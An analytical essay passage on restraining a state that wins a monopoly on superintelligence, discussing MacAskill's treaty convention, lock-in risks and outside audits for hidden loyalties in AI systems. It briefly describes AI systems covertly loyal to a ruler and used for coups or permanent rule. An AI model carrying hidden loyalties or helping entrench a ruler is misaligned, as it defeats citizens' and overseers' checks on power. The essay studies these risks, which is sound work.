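The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries the dictators stepped down. They had no army that would have followed them against the rest of Rome. By the first century BC, many soldiers depended on their generals for land and money. Sulla used such an army to become dictator without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later held the office for life. The time limit had held while dictators depended on people who expected them to obey it, but an enforcer with robot soldiers would not depend on such people.

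Developers could perhaps build the handover date into the AI, so that on that date it would stop obeying the old board and start obeying the new body. This would require that the owners be unable to retrain the AI. Someone would also have to decide beforehand who belonged to the new body and what would happen if a dictator had taken over the body.

### MacAskill's convention

MacAskill's other proposal would bring governments together while they can still influence the outcome. As Forethought summarises it, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month once a panel of experts decided that AI had crossed an agreed threshold, and would invite other countries to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion. To take part, those countries would also have to pause verifiably and not steal models. The treaties might cover AI itself, new weapons, resources in space, and how to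 preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

He wants the threshold to be late enough that governments take the danger seriously but early enough that threats against the leader still work. With a six-month lead, the United States could set aside a month for the treaties, but that is very short for so many. The conference that finished the United Nations Charter took two months, even though the great powers had already agreed on much of the text, so most of the drafting would have to happen beforehand.

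The obvious objection is that the United States would resume development after the convention and might soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might honor them anyway, and that the treaties could move further development into an international project. The second answer is much better, because an international project would change who held the power. But the United States would have to agree to the project during that month, and MacAskill expects that it would still be in charge.

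### The least bad holder

Supporters of racing can admit that all these restraints are weak and still want to win. They argue that someone will hold this power whatever they do, and that a constitutional democracy is the least bad candidate. It has courts, elections and a free press, and many of its officials believe in limits on power. MacAskill and Hadshar call democratic government the best approach to political power tried so far. If the only choice were between an American monopoly that might become a dictatorship and a Chinese one that would be a dictatorship from the start, most people who value freedom would choose the American one.

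Katzke and Futerman answer that a secret race, run without public input, damages the institutions that make a democracy the better choice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) adds that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state faces no political consequences at home for centralising. A democracy may still be better than its rival after a race, but its advantage would probably be smaller than it looks now.

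The stronger answer is that the decision might be permanent. Lock-in means that one group's errors or values become impossible to change. People have outlived dictators, voted out bad governments and copied better ones abroad. A ruler with superintelligence could prevent all of this, and could leave AI systems to pursue his goals after he died. Suppose each presidential election had a 5% chance of choosing someone who would use the AI to stay in power, perhaps permanently. Over ten elections, or about forty years, the chance of electing at least one such president would be about 40%.

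Even a well-meaning enforcer could lock in a serious moral mistake. The United States of 1789 was one of the freest countries of its time, but its constitution protected slavery. If its founders could have made their system permanent and imposed it on the world, they would have locked in slavery too. People today are presumably also wrong about something important, and an enforcer that sincerely shared their values could preserve the mistake.

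A permanent commitment binding the enforcer would protect foreign countries from a future president, but it would also lock in its drafters' mistakes. If the commitment can be changed, whoever can change it must be restrained instead. The most promising solution is to require several parties to consent to any change, none of which can dismiss or overpower the others, but this is hard to arrange when the enforcer has a monopoly on advanced AI.

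The claim that someone will hold this power anyway is also open to doubt. If the intelligence explosion is slow, or if several countries keep up with each other, no monopoly would arise on its own, but an enforced ban would create one. Nobody would hold the power during a negotiated halt. Supporters would have to show that both outcomes are unlikely before they could justify the strategy just by comparing an American monopoly with a Chinese one.

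### What would count as a credible restraint

A credible restraint would have to be in place before the enforcer won and work even if the enforcer later wanted to escape it. Other parties would need their own means of acting against the enforcer, such as control over hardware that the superintelligence couldn't run without, or a comparable AI system. They would also need a way to check whether the enforcer was keeping its promises, including whether it was running AI anywhere else.

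No country or company appears to have accepted anything like this. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues found that developers and governments had no agreed rules against using AI in a coup, that existing guardrails and security would be too easy to bypass, and that nothing robust ensured several actors would keep enough power to resist. Some of their proposals would be fairly easy to adopt now, such as outside audits for hidden loyalties and contract terms that bar governments from using AI for partisan ends. These would lower the risk of a coup on the way to superintelligence, but most would stop working if the government they restrained gained a decisive strategic advantage.

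The restraints that work today are less formal. American AI companies are only a few months apart, China is about six months behind, other nuclear powers can retaliate, and armies still consist of people. To impose its ban, an enforcer would have to overcome foreign resistance and probably bring its domestic competitors under control. The main remaining check would then be people in its own government who could still refuse orders, and only for as long as the enforcer chose not to replace them.
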